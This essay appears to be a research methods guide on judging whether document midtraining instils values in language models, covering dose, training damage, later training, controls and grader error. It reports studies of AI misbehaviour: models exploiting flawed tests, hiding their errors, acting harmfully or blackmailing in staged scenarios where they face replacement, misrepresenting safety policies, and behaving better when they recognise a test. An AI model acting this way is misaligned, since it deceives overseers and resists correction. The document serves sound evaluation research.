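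Passing a check at a single dose is weaker evidence than a pair of curves. For *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), Jose and Stastny midtrained a model on about 200 million tokens of documents saying that exploiting flawed tests is acceptable because it helps developers find the flaws. The model passed tests of whether it believed this. They hoped the belief would keep the model from becoming more broadly misaligned when reinforcement learning later taught it to exploit such tests, but it became more misaligned than a model trained without the documents. In the same setting, 59 million tokens were enough to link exploiting tests with a particular style of ethical reasoning, so documents could shape what the model learned later. But that link was new to the model, and overriding an existing association may take a larger dose than creating a new one. Jose and Stastny name the scale of their training as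 the study's biggest limitation.

### When training damages the model

Training can damage a model, so a team shouldn't automatically use the largest dose its budget allows. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, a research note from June 2026, reports signs of damage in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw or an unusual character for study. Most kept their scores on a test of general knowledge but became worse at following instructions. One used its reasoning format correctly only 56% of the time, down from 100%. Several had trained on synthetic documents about an invented AI called PRISM-4, and about 15% of their responses mentioned it or its invented maker. In a sample of the responses with such mentions, 41% were answers to questions unrelated to AI.

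Readers disputed how much this proves. One of the developers replied that their team had trained the models without reasoning, in a different format, which probably explains the broken reasoning. Another reader noted that a model trained to be poetic will naturally follow precise instructions less well. Both replies are reasonable, and the note didn't vary the amount of training, so it can't show how much is too much. The leaked text is harder to dismiss, and it matters more here because it came from training on synthetic documents.

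*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (De la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) found a clear loss of ability in value-trained models released by Li and colleagues. The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of difficult science questions, compared with 46% after demonstration fine-tuning alone and 57% with both midtraining and demonstration fine-tuning. In a similar run by De la Fuente and Conmy, the trained model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original.

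Damage of this kind can look like better values. A model that finishes only 71% of the 200 tasks and hides errors in 30% of those will leave about 43 hidden errors, instead of the 60 it would leave if it finished them all. Damage can also conceal a real improvement. Suppose the comparison model makes 80 errors, the trained model makes 120, and each hides 60. The trained model admits half of its errors instead of a quarter, but a count of hidden errors would not show this. The team should therefore report unfinished tasks separately, and report errors made as well as errors hidden.

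De la Fuente and Conmy also tested whether damage to the model explained its improved behavior. They added 2,956 of the original model's own answers to general questions, which made up about 23% of the resulting fine-tuning examples. The model then answered 69% of the science questions correctly, and its rate of misconduct was 4%, compared with at least 40% for the original model. Since the repaired model still behaved well, damage can't have caused most of the improvement. A different model's answers to the same general questions did not restore the lost ability, so the damage seems to come partly from imitating another model's writing. A team that sees damage at a high dose should therefore try changing the mixture before lowering the dose.

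*How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) recommends checking a model's general abilities and the naturalness of its output, as well as the behaviour the training was meant to produce. In a dose experiment, it makes sense to run these checks at every dose. In Fan's experiment, the strongest setting left 28% of the gratitude answers unreadable, so the results at that setting describe only the readable ones.

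### Beyond the largest dose

If the dose-response curve is flat up to 400 million tokens, somebody may suggest trying a billion. A fitted curve can be extended to any dose, but its estimates become unreliable outside the range tested. *Median effective dose of intravenous nalmefene for preventing sufentanil-induced cough in children* describes a trial with four doses, from zero to 0.1 micrograms per kilogram. The estimated ED50 was 0.064, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.036 to 0.096. The estimated dose for 95% of the effect was 0.242, more than twice the highest dose tested, and its interval ran from 0.114 to 1.948, a seventeenfold range. The researchers called that estimate exploratory.

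A team can often do better by reporting a bound. In *Structure-Affinity Correlations and Separable Optical Activity in Carbon Nanotube Protein Coronas*, a laboratory study of proteins binding to nanotubes, the researchers gave only a lower bound when the half-maximal concentration lay above their tested range. The Hill curve provides such a bound for training. If the gain at the largest dose D is at most g, then

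ED50 ≥ D × (Emax/g − 1)^(1/h).

Suppose the team can rule out a gain of more than 5 points at 400 million tokens. For the documents to eventually add 40 points, the ED50 would have to be at least 2.8 billion tokens if h is 1, about 1.1 billion if h is 2, and about 650 million if h is 4. The minimum falls as the curve gets steeper, so flat results up to the largest dose can't rule out a steep rise just above it. The team can safely conclude only that these documents add no more than 5 points at the doses it tested.

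Even that conclusion may not hold for another model. O'Brien and colleagues tuned their settings, including the amount of data, on the 120-billion-parameter model. The same approach was not consistently effective on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family and had mixed results on a 550-billion-parameter one. A dose that works in a small pilot is therefore only a first guess for a larger model. Many of these experiments also tested models only after further fine-tuning, so a flat dose-response curve could mean that the value training worked at every dose but the later fine-tuning undid it.

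## What did later training do to the values?

A model usually goes through much more training after the stage meant to teach it values, and many teams test only the finished model. Suppose the team with the mistake-admitting rule trains a model on documents about the rule, turns it into an assistant, and then trains it on coding problems with reinforcement learning. The finished model leaves 60 errors hidden, and so does the comparison model. At least four histories could have led to this result:

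- The model never learned the rule.
- The model learned the rule, and later training erased it.
- The model still knows the rule, but later training taught it a habit that overrides the rule.
- The model knows the rule, but nothing in its later training elicited it, meaning that nothing led the model to act on it.

The team would respond to each of the four cases differently. It might write better documents, repeat the value training later, remove the conflicting examples or add demonstrations. The result doesn't count against the rule in any of these cases.

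### Testing along the way

The team can tell these histories apart by saving a copy of the model after each stage and testing every copy for both recall and behaviour. It should put the comparison model through the same later stages, because ordinary assistant training can also change how often a model admits mistakes.

| What happened | Just after the documents | At the end of training | What should bring out the behaviour |
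|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Fails recall | Fails recall | Teaching the rule properly |
| Erased | Passes recall | Fails recall | Teaching the rule again |
| Overridden | Passes recall | Passes recall, fails the behaviour test | Repeating the later training without the conflicting examples |
| Never elicited | Passes recall, fails the behaviour test | Passes recall, fails the behaviour test | Adding demonstrations that fit the rule |

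A model can learn a rule but not act on it until it has been trained on demonstrations. If those demonstrations conflict with the rule, the model doesn't follow it at any checkpoint, and the team can't tell whether the rule was overridden or never elicited. To find out, the team needs branches, which are copies of one checkpoint that each get different later training.

A model that fails a recall test may still retain the rule. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), a paper on removing knowledge from models, uses a relearning test that Deeb and Roger developed in 2024. In this test, researchers fine-tune the model on text about the topic that leaves out the answers to the test questions. If the model's accuracy recovers, the knowledge was suppressed rather than removed. A value-training team could fine-tune its model on text about professional standards that never mentions admitting mistakes.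 It should also fine-tune the comparison model on this text, since the text might teach some of the rule by itself.

Small-scale experiments suggest that fine-tuning overrides what a model has learned much faster than it erases it. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small models on an invented grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models soon almost stopped producing the dropped rules, but they could still interpret text that used them, and lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more training. The time to suppress a rule was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time to erode the underlying representation was inversely proportional to its square, so cutting the learning rate to a tenth would slow suppression about tenfold and erosion about a hundredfold.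 A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one showed a similar gap. If values behave like grammar, which nobody has established, a short round of fine-tuning is more likely to override a value than to erase it.

Testing a single checkpoint can also mislead. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, taught a model facts about two groups of invented people and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled those of only one group. Recall of facts about the other group collapsed, partly recovered without further training on those facts, and later declined for good. When the new people resembled both groups, recall of both declined slowly and steadily. A team that tested the model only during the collapse would have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone, which is a good reason to test several checkpoints within each stage.

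### The Dispatch experiments

The Dispatch task of Baines and colleagues is the most thorough test of what later training does to midtrained values. The model assigns crews to trading voyages and sees each crew's skill rating, specialties, recent work and price.

The researchers compared three kinds of midtraining. The Charter documents describe AI dispatchers who follow seven rules. Three rules determine which crews qualify, for example by requiring enough skill for the voyage. The other four rank the qualifying crews, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. None of the rules is based on price. The Coin documents describe dispatchers who maximize profit by choosing the cheapest crew. The control models trained on the same amount of unrelated text.

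All the models then had general chat training, followed by fine-tuning on 8,192 example assignments. Because the rules ignore price, the researchers could generate any number of ambiguous examples, where the Charter's crew was also the cheapest. They then tested the models on voyages where the Charter's crew was not the cheapest. The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, chose the Charter's crew after 190 million tokens of midtraining.

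| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Control | Coin documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 16% | 19% |
| All ambiguous | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| Ambiguous, but 2% favour the cheapest crew | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| Ambiguous, but 2% favour the Charter's crew | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the Charter's crew | 98% | 98% | 92% |

The same Charter documents raised the rate by 53 percentage points over the control after training on purely ambiguous examples, by 8 points after the mix that slightly favoured profit, and not at all when every example favoured the Charter. A team that ran only one version could have reported a large benefit, a small one or none.

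The first row is harder to interpret because many answers were unusable, including 57% of the control model's. Among answers that chose either the Charter's crew or the cheapest one, both the Charter model and the control model picked the Charter's crew about 70% of the time. The 12- and 27-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. At that stage, there was hardly any sign that training on the documents had led the models to put the Charter ahead of price. Training on ambiguous examples brought out that preference, even though none of the examples showed the model putting the Charter ahead of price.

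Later training also determined whether larger doses appeared to work. Baines and colleagues gave the 12-billion-parameter model between 1 million and 50 million tokens of Charter documents. After ambiguous fine-tuning, its rate of following the Charter rose steadily with the dose, from 18% to 65%. After the conflicting mix, in which 2% of examples favoured profit, the rate rose only from 7% to 9%. The largest model, given a billion tokens, followed the Charter 89% of the time after ambiguous fine-tuning but only 17% after the conflicting mix. A team that measured the effect of dose only after the conflicting mix would have concluded that the documents did almost nothing at any dose.

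The researchers also tried a mix in which 10% of the examples favoured the Charter, 10% favoured profit and the rest were ambiguous. Most of the benefit of midtraining disappeared with this balanced mix too, so the collapse in the conflicting mix probably wasn't only due to all of its informative examples favouring profit.

### Was the Charter erased or overridden?

The conflicting examples seem to have overridden the Charter without erasing it. The model that followed it 13% of the time did about as well on a quiz about the Charter's clauses as the model that followed it 90% of the time. It was also about as likely to recite the rules when asked how it would choose a crew, and to say that it preferred following rules to making a profit. Conversation alone would not have shown that one model had largely stopped following the Charter.

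The effect of price supports the same conclusion. The researchers varied how much more the Charter's crew cost than the cheapest one. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter model chose the Charter's crew about equally often at every price. After the conflicting mix, its choices depended heavily on the extra cost, which suggests that some preference for the Charter remained but could be outweighed by price.

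In another experiment, they reminded Charter-trained models at test time to act as AI dispatchers or to follow the Charter. Neither reminder made a significant difference, but listing all the rules did. A model may therefore be able to recite a rule in conversation but not use it in a task, in which case "overridden" is too simple a description. A team can run this check with little effort. If only the full text of the rules helps, the model may need practice in applying them as well as fewer conflicting examples.

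### Rules without demonstrations

Developers can't demonstrate every situation a model will meet. Much of midtraining's appeal is that it might teach rules that never appear in the fine-tuning examples. Baines and colleagues tested this with fine-tuning examples that always favoured the Charter, but only five of the seven rules ever decided the choice. The other two, a weekly limit on voyages and a preference for crews with more deferrals, appeared only in the midtraining documents.

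The control models learned the five demonstrated rules as well as the Charter models did. On the two undemonstrated rules, GLM-4.5-Air scored 53% with the Charter documents and 19% without them, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 37% with them and 26% without. The documents taught GLM something that the demonstrations had not, but not reliably enough to depend on. A team that tested only the demonstrated rules would have missed this, because the demonstrations alone brought both models close to a perfect score on those rules.

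The documents contained many worked examples of dispatchers applying the rules. When the researchers replaced the examples of the two undemonstrated rules with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models. In a separate experiment on the 12-billion-parameter model, they removed the worked examples for all seven rules. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the model trained without them followed the Charter 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the model trained on the usual documents and 22% for the control. Some of the apparent learning from descriptions may therefore be learning from demonstrations in the documents.

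### Reinforcement learning and small models

Replacing supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. The researchers midtrained a Gemma 4 base model and added the change in its weights to the public chat version. They report that Charter midtraining gave an uplift of 34% after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The drop may be smaller than this suggests, because their full results show a gap of 20 percentage points for what appears to be the same supervised comparison. With written reasoning, the Charter model had a moderate advantage before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterwards. It sometimes quoted the Charter word for word while reasoning but still picked the cheapest crew.

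The full results contain one exception to the finding that midtraining did not influence the 4-billion-parameter model. With 50 million tokens of documents and 2% of the examples favouring the Charter, that model followed the Charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for the control. This is a single training run, so the difference may be chance. It could also mean that the small model had learned something from the documents but needed clearer demonstrations to act on it.

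Most of these results come from a single seed. Chance is still unlikely to explain a fall from 90% to 13%, especially since a similar reversal occurred in the 12- and 27-billion-parameter models, but the smaller differences are much less certain. A second invented setting, a fictional version of the Python programming language, gave broadly similar results. The researchers also point out that Dispatch is a simple task, that they tested only a few model families, and that AI companies probably have better midtraining methods.

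### Documents and demonstrations together

Li and colleagues give the strongest evidence that documents and demonstrations can work better together. In a toy experiment, they trained one copy of a model on documents that attributed its cheese preferences to a love of affordable things, and another copy on documents that attributed the same preferences to a love of American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical statements of those preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data was consistent with either value, and the documents influenced which one each copy learned.

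They then tested the model in staged scenarios where it works as a company's email agent, learns that it may be replaced, and could prevent this by doing something harmful. The demonstrations were ordinary conversations that didn't resemble these scenarios.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
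| Documents and demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

Li and colleagues write that neither documents nor demonstrations alone worked nearly as well as both together. For demonstrations, this is clearly true of Qwen2.5 but less so of Qwen3, where demonstrations alone achieved most of the reduction. When Baines and colleagues retested the released Qwen3 models, they measured 14% with demonstrations alone and 11% with both.

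Doing better together doesn't prove synergy, because two separate benefits might simply add up. Baines and colleagues propose a stricter test. Let T be the score on the intended trait. The synergy is

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

which is above zero only if the combination gains more than the two separate gains added together. For the largest Dispatch model with ambiguous examples, using the figures in the earlier table, this is 90 − 37 − 33 + 16, or 36 percentage points. When every example favours the Charter, it is 98 − 98 − 33 + 16, or −17, because the demonstrations leave the documents nothing to add. The unusable answers before fine-tuning make both figures rough.

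Baines and colleagues applied this test to their own version of the cheese experiment, with six models and two values. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. In some cases, the documents shifted the model's values just as much without the cheese data. The synergy is probably real in some models, but a team can't assume it will appear in a new one.

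Even so, testing documents without demonstrations can badly understate their effect. Demonstrations usually fit several explanations, and documents can make one of them more likely, but this effect appears only when there are demonstrations to explain. The quarantine documents from O'Brien and colleagues worked this way. They were meant to change what a model learned from later fine-tuning on dangerous advice, and in the 120-billion-parameter model they reduced the average rate of misconduct on broader tests from 41% to 17%. Testing that model before the fine-tuning could not have measured this benefit.

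### Does the effect last?

Midtrained values can survive reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a small Claude model. One had only general fine-tuning. The other three were first trained on documents about Claude's constitution. Of these, one was then trained on the same general data, one on demonstrations of harmless behaviour, and one on conversations about Claude's values. The researchers then trained all four versions with reinforcement learning and tested them along the way. The versions trained on the documents kept their advantage, which added to the improvement from reinforcement learning.

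The reinforcement learning in this experiment was also meant to make the model harmless, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. The experiment shows that such training doesn't make the documents redundant, but not that their effect would survive training that rewards something else. The researchers say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in an environment that encourages cheating. OpenAI found that the effects of midtraining tended to fade when models were later trained to reason.

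Later training can weaken a value even when the training is unrelated to it. De la Fuente and Conmy fine-tuned two models released by Li and colleagues on general questions that the original model had answered. The model trained only on demonstrations lost up to 88% of its improvement in behaviour, while the model that had also been midtrained lost up to 39%. Both got better at science questions during this training, so a team that tested only their abilities would have missed the loss. Each result comes from one seed, but the gap suggests that midtraining on documents can protect a value from unrelated training.

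Baines and colleagues also found some protection against opposing data. They repeated the email-agent experiment on Qwen2.5, replacing 2% of the demonstrations with ones that violated the specification. Misconduct was 31% with midtraining and 65% without it. When they replaced 20%, the midtrained model was as bad as one with no value training. Midtraining still helped much more here than against the conflicting examples in Dispatch.

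The evidence from *Alignment midtraining for animals* is more mixed than its headline result suggests. The researchers taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compassion for animals, using either documents or question-and-answer pairs, then fine-tuned both versions on unrelated instructions. The table shows the models' scores on a 26-question test of reasoning about animal welfare.

| Unrelated examples | Trained on documents | Trained on question-and-answer pairs |
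|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model lost 29 points in the first round of unrelated training, which is strong evidence that the effect can fade. But its score rose in the second round, and the gap closed because the other model's score rose more. Both models had been taught compassion for animals, so the final tie doesn't show that either had lost it. To test for that loss, the researchers would have needed to compare them with a model that had gone through the same unrelated training without any animal data. The document-trained model had also seen about 27 times as many tokens about compassion, so its early lead is hard to attribute to the format.

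In a separate experiment, later supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but later reinforcement learning with a reward for general helpfulness did not. In Dispatch, reinforcement learning weakened the effect more than supervised fine-tuning did, so neither method reliably preserves the trained values better than the other.

The researchers note that *Alignment Pretraining* found effects that persisted through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training. They suspect the order of training explains why their own results differ, since they added documents to a model that was already an assistant. That explanation fits the comparison in the table but not their experiment on types of later training, which started from a base model and still lost much of the effect under supervised fine-tuning.

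### What one recipe can establish

A negative result after one post-training recipe is evidence about the documents combined with that recipe. That may be enough for a company with a fixed recipe that is deciding whether to add the documents. It is a poor reason to abandon the value, because the same documents might have produced a large improvement with a different recipe. In the earlier calculation, the team had to be nearly 99% sure that later training preserved what the model had learned. In Dispatch, changing 164 examples was enough to stop later training from preserving it, so a team that hasn't examined its later data can't be nearly that confident.

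The team should therefore search its post-training data for cases where the rewarded answer conflicts with the rule. For the rule about admitting mistakes, these are tasks where the model made an error and could either report it or submit work that looked finished. There may be only a few hundred of them among a million ordinary examples, so a random sample could easily miss them.

The team should also train three branches from the midtrained checkpoint. One might get general chat training only. Another could add demonstrations that fit the rule without fully teaching it, such as an assistant that reports its errors in spreadsheets but never in code. A third would go through the real pipeline, including reinforcement learning on coding problems. The comparison model needs the same three branches. Suppose the trained model leaves 30 errors hidden after the demonstrations, compared with 50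 for the comparison model, but both leave 60 after the real pipeline. The rule can evidently help, so the team should look at how it rewards code. If the two models match in every branch, even though the trained one reports the errors it knows about, the team should mainly suspect the rule itself.

Running a branch takes much less training than repeating the whole experiment. Baines and colleagues used up to a billion tokens for midtraining, but only 2 to 10 million for each round of fine-tuning on demonstrations. But if the demonstrations teach the rule so completely that both models score 98%, you can't tell from the branch whether the documents added anything.

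## Could the experiment have detected an effect?

If the comparison model already scores 98%, even excellent documents can't look useful. Drug researchers would say such a test lacks assay sensitivity, which the FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. When a new drug does no better than a placebo, either the drug doesn't work or the trial couldn't detect its effect.

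The guideline lists depression, anxiety and angina among the conditions in which researchers can't reliably show that effective drugs beat a placebo. *The clinical effectiveness of sertraline in primary care*, a trial of an established antidepressant, found no convincing benefit for depressive symptoms within six weeks and only weak evidence of a small benefit at twelve weeks. If sertraline had been a new drug, its developer might have dropped it because of the six-week result.

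A trial with three groups avoids this problem. One group gets the new drug, one gets a placebo, and one gets a drug already known to work. If the known drug beats the placebo and the new drug doesn't, the new drug probably doesn't work. If neither beats the placebo, the trial has failed and we learn almost nothing about the new drug.

Most mistakes in running a trial, such as letting patients skip their pills, make the groups look more alike. The FDA points out that researchers therefore have less reason to be careful when they hope to find no difference. Similarly, someone who wants to show that a value-training method doesn't work can get a negative result by applying the method badly.

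### Adding a treatment that should work

In value training, the equivalent of the known drug is a positive control, an arm (a group of models given the same treatment) whose treatment should certainly work. For the rule about admitting mistakes, the obvious choice is a few thousand demonstrations of an assistant finding and reporting errors in its own work. Suppose a model trained on these leaves 15 errors hidden in the 200 tasks, while the comparison model and the model trained on documents both leave 60. A large improvement was evidently possible with these tasks, this grader and this original model, but the documents did not produce one.

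The Dispatch experiments include an arm like this. Models that had never read the Charter documents still chose the Charter's crew 98% of the time after demonstrations that always favoured it. This showed that the test could detect Charter-following, so Baines and colleagues could rule out an insensitive test as the reason a Charter-trained model followed the Charter only 13% of the time after conflicting examples.

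A positive control can fail as well. The first refusal transcripts that Kutasov and colleagues tried would have seemed an ideal choice, but they reduced misconduct only modestly. A team using them as its positive control might have decided that the test was insensitive, although better transcripts later produced a large improvement on the same test. It helps to have several controls, each of which relies on more of the experiment than the one before:

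- Give the grader finished work in which people have written clear admissions of error. This tests only the grader.
- Put the rule in an untrained model's instructions. This also tests whether the model can follow the rule on these tasks.
- Train a model on demonstrations. This also tests the fine-tuning.
- Train a model on documents that changed behaviour in an earlier experiment. This tests the document training, though on a different lesson.

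If the first two work and the demonstrations don't, the team should look for a fault in the fine-tuning before it doubts the test.

Even a successful positive control shows only that the experiment can detect an effect of that size. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small model that can reason before it answers, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. The share of subtly harmful answers varied from none to all. Earlier research had shown that training on such answers can make a model behave worse on unrelated questions, so the all-harmful version was the positive control. Kaplan then measured how often each model declined resources or power that its task didn't require. The all-harmful model declined 12 percentage points less often than a model trained only on correct answers, so the test could detect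 a change of that size.

The model trained on 75% harmful answers, however, scored within about a point of the model trained on correct ones. When Kaplan switched off its reasoning, the gap grew to 30 points. The first test was accurate, since the model's answers had changed very little with reasoning on. But concluding that the training had done nothing would have been badly wrong, even though the positive control had worked. A team should therefore add a weaker positive control, such as training on a tenth of the demonstrations, whose effect is about as large as the one it hopes to find. If the model can reason before answering, the team should test it with reasoning on and off.

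### What the other arms rule out

A placebo group shows what would have happened without the drug. In value training, several different comparisons could play that part.

| Comparison arm | What the model trains on | If it does as well as the model trained on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | Nothing beyond what all the models get | The treatment as a whole brought no benefit |
| Unrelated documents | The same number of tokens of other text | The content of the documents brought no benefit |
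| Rival specification | Similar documents about another good value, such as politeness | Any documents about a well-behaved AI might have done the same |
| Opposite specification | Similar documents in which good assistants keep quiet about errors | What the documents teach about errors makes no difference to the behaviour |

The choice of comparison model can determine whether a result looks negative. Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice made Llama 3.1 8B refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original model. Qwen with its reasoning off refused 31 points fewer. Suppose a team's value documents raise refusals by 19 points but fine-tuning itself lowers them by 19. A comparison with the original model would show no effect, while a comparison with a model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show the gain. Both comparisons are useful, because a developer also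 needs to know whether the whole treatment improves the model.

The documents in the rival and opposite arms should differ from the main ones only in what they teach. For Dispatch, Baines and colleagues had a model plan each document's title, audience and summary from a 52-word description of the shipping business that mentioned neither the Charter nor profit. A single writing model then produced two versions of each document, one for each rule. The control models were trained on ordinary pretraining text instead, so unlike the Charter models, they were trained on no synthetic documents about dispatchers. Comparing the Charter and Coin models is therefore a cleaner test of whether the rule itself matters, but it can't show which of the two models the training changed.

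An opposite specification is especially useful when the comparison model has no room to improve. When every Dispatch demonstration favoured the Charter, the Charter model could only tie with the control model. The Coin model scored six points lower than the control, which is a hint, from a single run, that midtraining still had some influence. OpenAI also included an arm with opposite values in its midtraining experiments. A change in such an arm doesn't guarantee that the intended documents could work, since it may be easier to make a model behave worse than better.

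### Two experiments that depend on their controls

The cheese experiment of Li and colleagues compares two copies of a model given rival specifications. Both had the same fine-tuning on cheese preferences, so the cheese data alone can't explain why one came to favour affordable things and the other American things. Extra training can't explain it either, because both copies had read synthetic documents. The researchers repeated the training with four seeds, so chance is also an unlikely explanation.

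This comparison doesn't show how the documents worked. They may have changed what the model learned from the cheese data, as the researchers intended, or they may have made it more pro-American whether or not it saw the cheese data. Separating these explanations requires models trained on the documents without the cheese data. Li and colleagues included such models and found that they picked up the values less well than models trained on both. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment on six models, three became more pro-American without the cheese data than with it.

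The synergy between documents and cheese data also depended on the value. In Llama it was 16 percentage points for American values and indistinguishable from zero for affordability. In Mistral Nemo it was 20 points for affordability and about one point for American values. A team that tested one model and one value could therefore have found a large synergy or almost none, depending on which pair it chose. Llama's success with American values also couldn't serve as a positive control for affordability, because the two values had different tests, and an effect on one test doesn't show that the other is sensitive enough to detect one.

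In their comparison of rules and reasons, Li and colleagues use a version with subrules to control for length, since a longer specification might help regardless of what it adds. The table shows how often models misrepresented their safety policies to justify a harmful act.

| Specification | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

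In Qwen2.5, the reasons reduced the rate by 18 points. Subrules of equal length reduced it by 8, so only the remaining 10 points are good evidence that reasons have an advantage of their own. In Qwen3, reasons reduced the rate by two points more than subrules did, and the difference could not have been larger because the rate can't go below zero.

### How an evaluation can hide a change

A finer scale doesn't help when scores are bunched at one end. Kaplan had a second AI grader rate the answers from 1 to 7, in case the first grader's simple categories had missed partial changes. With reasoning on, 97% of the comparison model's answers got a 7, so the new scale left no more room for higher scores than the old one, and harder questions would have helped more.

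A model can also look robust because its misconduct rate has little room to rise. Li and colleagues mixed examples that violated their specification into the demonstrations, and misconduct in the midtrained Qwen2.5 rose only modestly. But the model's misconduct rate was already about 50% with no violating examples, and the original model's rate was about 70%. The same treatment had produced a rate of 5% elsewhere in their paper. When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment, their model started at 6% and reached 67% once a fifth of the examples violated the specification.

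Errors by the grader shrink the differences between models. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for this. On average, the share of answers in which the grader reports the behaviour is

(q₀ + q₁ − 1) × θ + (1 − q₀)

where

- θ is the true share of answers that show the behaviour,
- q₁ is the probability that the grader recognises the behaviour when it is there, and
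- q₀ is the probability that the grader correctly reports its absence.

Suppose q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.7, and training raises the share of errors a model discloses from 20% to 50%. The grader will report 42% before training and 60% after, so a gain of 30 percentage points will look like 18.

A grader's biases only partly cancel out when they are the same before and after training, although Kaplan argues that they do cancel. In the formula, subtracting one score from the other removes the constant term, 1 − q₀, but leaves the multiplier (0.6 in the example). Kaplan's own grader labelled every answer in a set of correct medical answers as safe, but caught only 77% of answers known to be harmful. If it was equally lenient with the trained models, it would have shrunk real differences in harmful advice by about a quarter.

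A team can correct for this by having people label a sample of answers, estimating q₀ and q₁ from the labels, and solving the formula for θ. The correction magnifies random error along with the difference. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with the error rates above and a reported share of 30%, the team would need about 200 labelled answers to get a confidence interval narrower than 10 points, even with unlimited test answers.

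The correction also assumes that the grader is equally accurate for both models, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns may not hold. Suppose the grader has no false positives, but detects 90% of the comparison model's admissions and only 36% of the trained model's, because the trained model words them differently. If the comparison model's true disclosure rate is 20% and the trained model's is 50%, the grader will report 18% for both. Human raters should therefore label answers from every arm without knowing which arm each came from.

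Models can also recognise a test and behave better than usual. If the comparison model does this, it may score so high that value training has no room to improve on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often. Kaplan had AI judges rate how test-like each question looked, and the average was about 6 out of 7. Among the questions on self-interest, the more test-like ones showed no larger or smaller changes than the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but it can't show how the models would have answered questions that seemed to come from real users.

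Training can change how often a model mentions being tested. In Kaplan's experiment, the original model did so on no more than 15% of questions, and a version trained on risky financial advice did so on 34%. Discarding those answers would leave different mixtures of questions in the two arms. It is safer to give every model both artificial and realistic tasks. Google DeepMind ran a realism check at the start of each of its audits for this reason.

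If a model loses abilities during training, its test results can look too good or too bad. Some of Google DeepMind's models looked better than they were because they had lost tool skills. If a test gives credit only for tasks completed honestly, the same loss will hide a real improvement. The team can detect the loss by adding tasks that need the same tools but contain no temptation. It should also count unanswered questions. After training on correct advice alone, Kaplan's reasoning model ran out of tokens at least once on 30% of questions, which the original model almost never did.

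### Testing at several distances from the training

A test can also be so unlike the training data that a model fails it despite having learned something useful. Google DeepMind trained its models on single replies to people seeking advice, and deliberately chose safety tests that differed from that training. In one, the model talks at length with a client whose delusions escalate. In two others, the model has tools and a reason to misuse them, such as a performance target or a threat to its autonomy. In the fourth, an auditor adapts its pressure on the model over five turns.

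These tests are well suited to showing that a trait carries over to new situations, and some faults are almost invisible without them. A model that gives up a sound opinion whenever the user objects can't reveal this in a single reply. But if a model had failed all four, the tests alone could not have shown whether it had learned a narrow version of the trait or nothing. For that, the team needs easier tests as well. The rule about admitting mistakes might have these five, if the documents mostly concern office work:

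| Test | What is new compared with the training data |
|---|---|
| Office work that the documents didn't use | Only the details |
| Recipes and repair instructions | The subject |
| A client who resists hearing about errors for five turns | The subject and the pressure |
| Tasks in which a tool reveals the model's error | The subject and the use of tools |
| The 200 original tasks | The model must find the error itself |

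If the trained model does better on the first two tests but not on the others, it has learned the rule too narrowly, and the team should vary the documents. If it does no better on the first test, the training has probably failed. If it improves on the first four but not on the last, it has learned to admit errors but not to find them. The team should also give the positive control the same tests, to check that each one can detect an improvement.

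### When the score improves for the wrong reason

Results on tests that resemble the training data are easy to misread, because a model can do well on them without behaving better elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues cut misconduct in their staged scenarios to about 1% by training on 85 million tokens of very similar scenarios, but this did not reduce misconduct on an automated audit kept separate from the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model with this kind of training, almost never committed blackmail in the staged scenarios, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data. The researchers consider such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it in general.

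Direct demonstrations are a good positive control for a test that resembles them, but they may not change the results of a broad audit even when the audit works. A better control for the audit would be the advice data that Kutasov and colleagues developed, which improved the audit's results more than the staged scenarios did.

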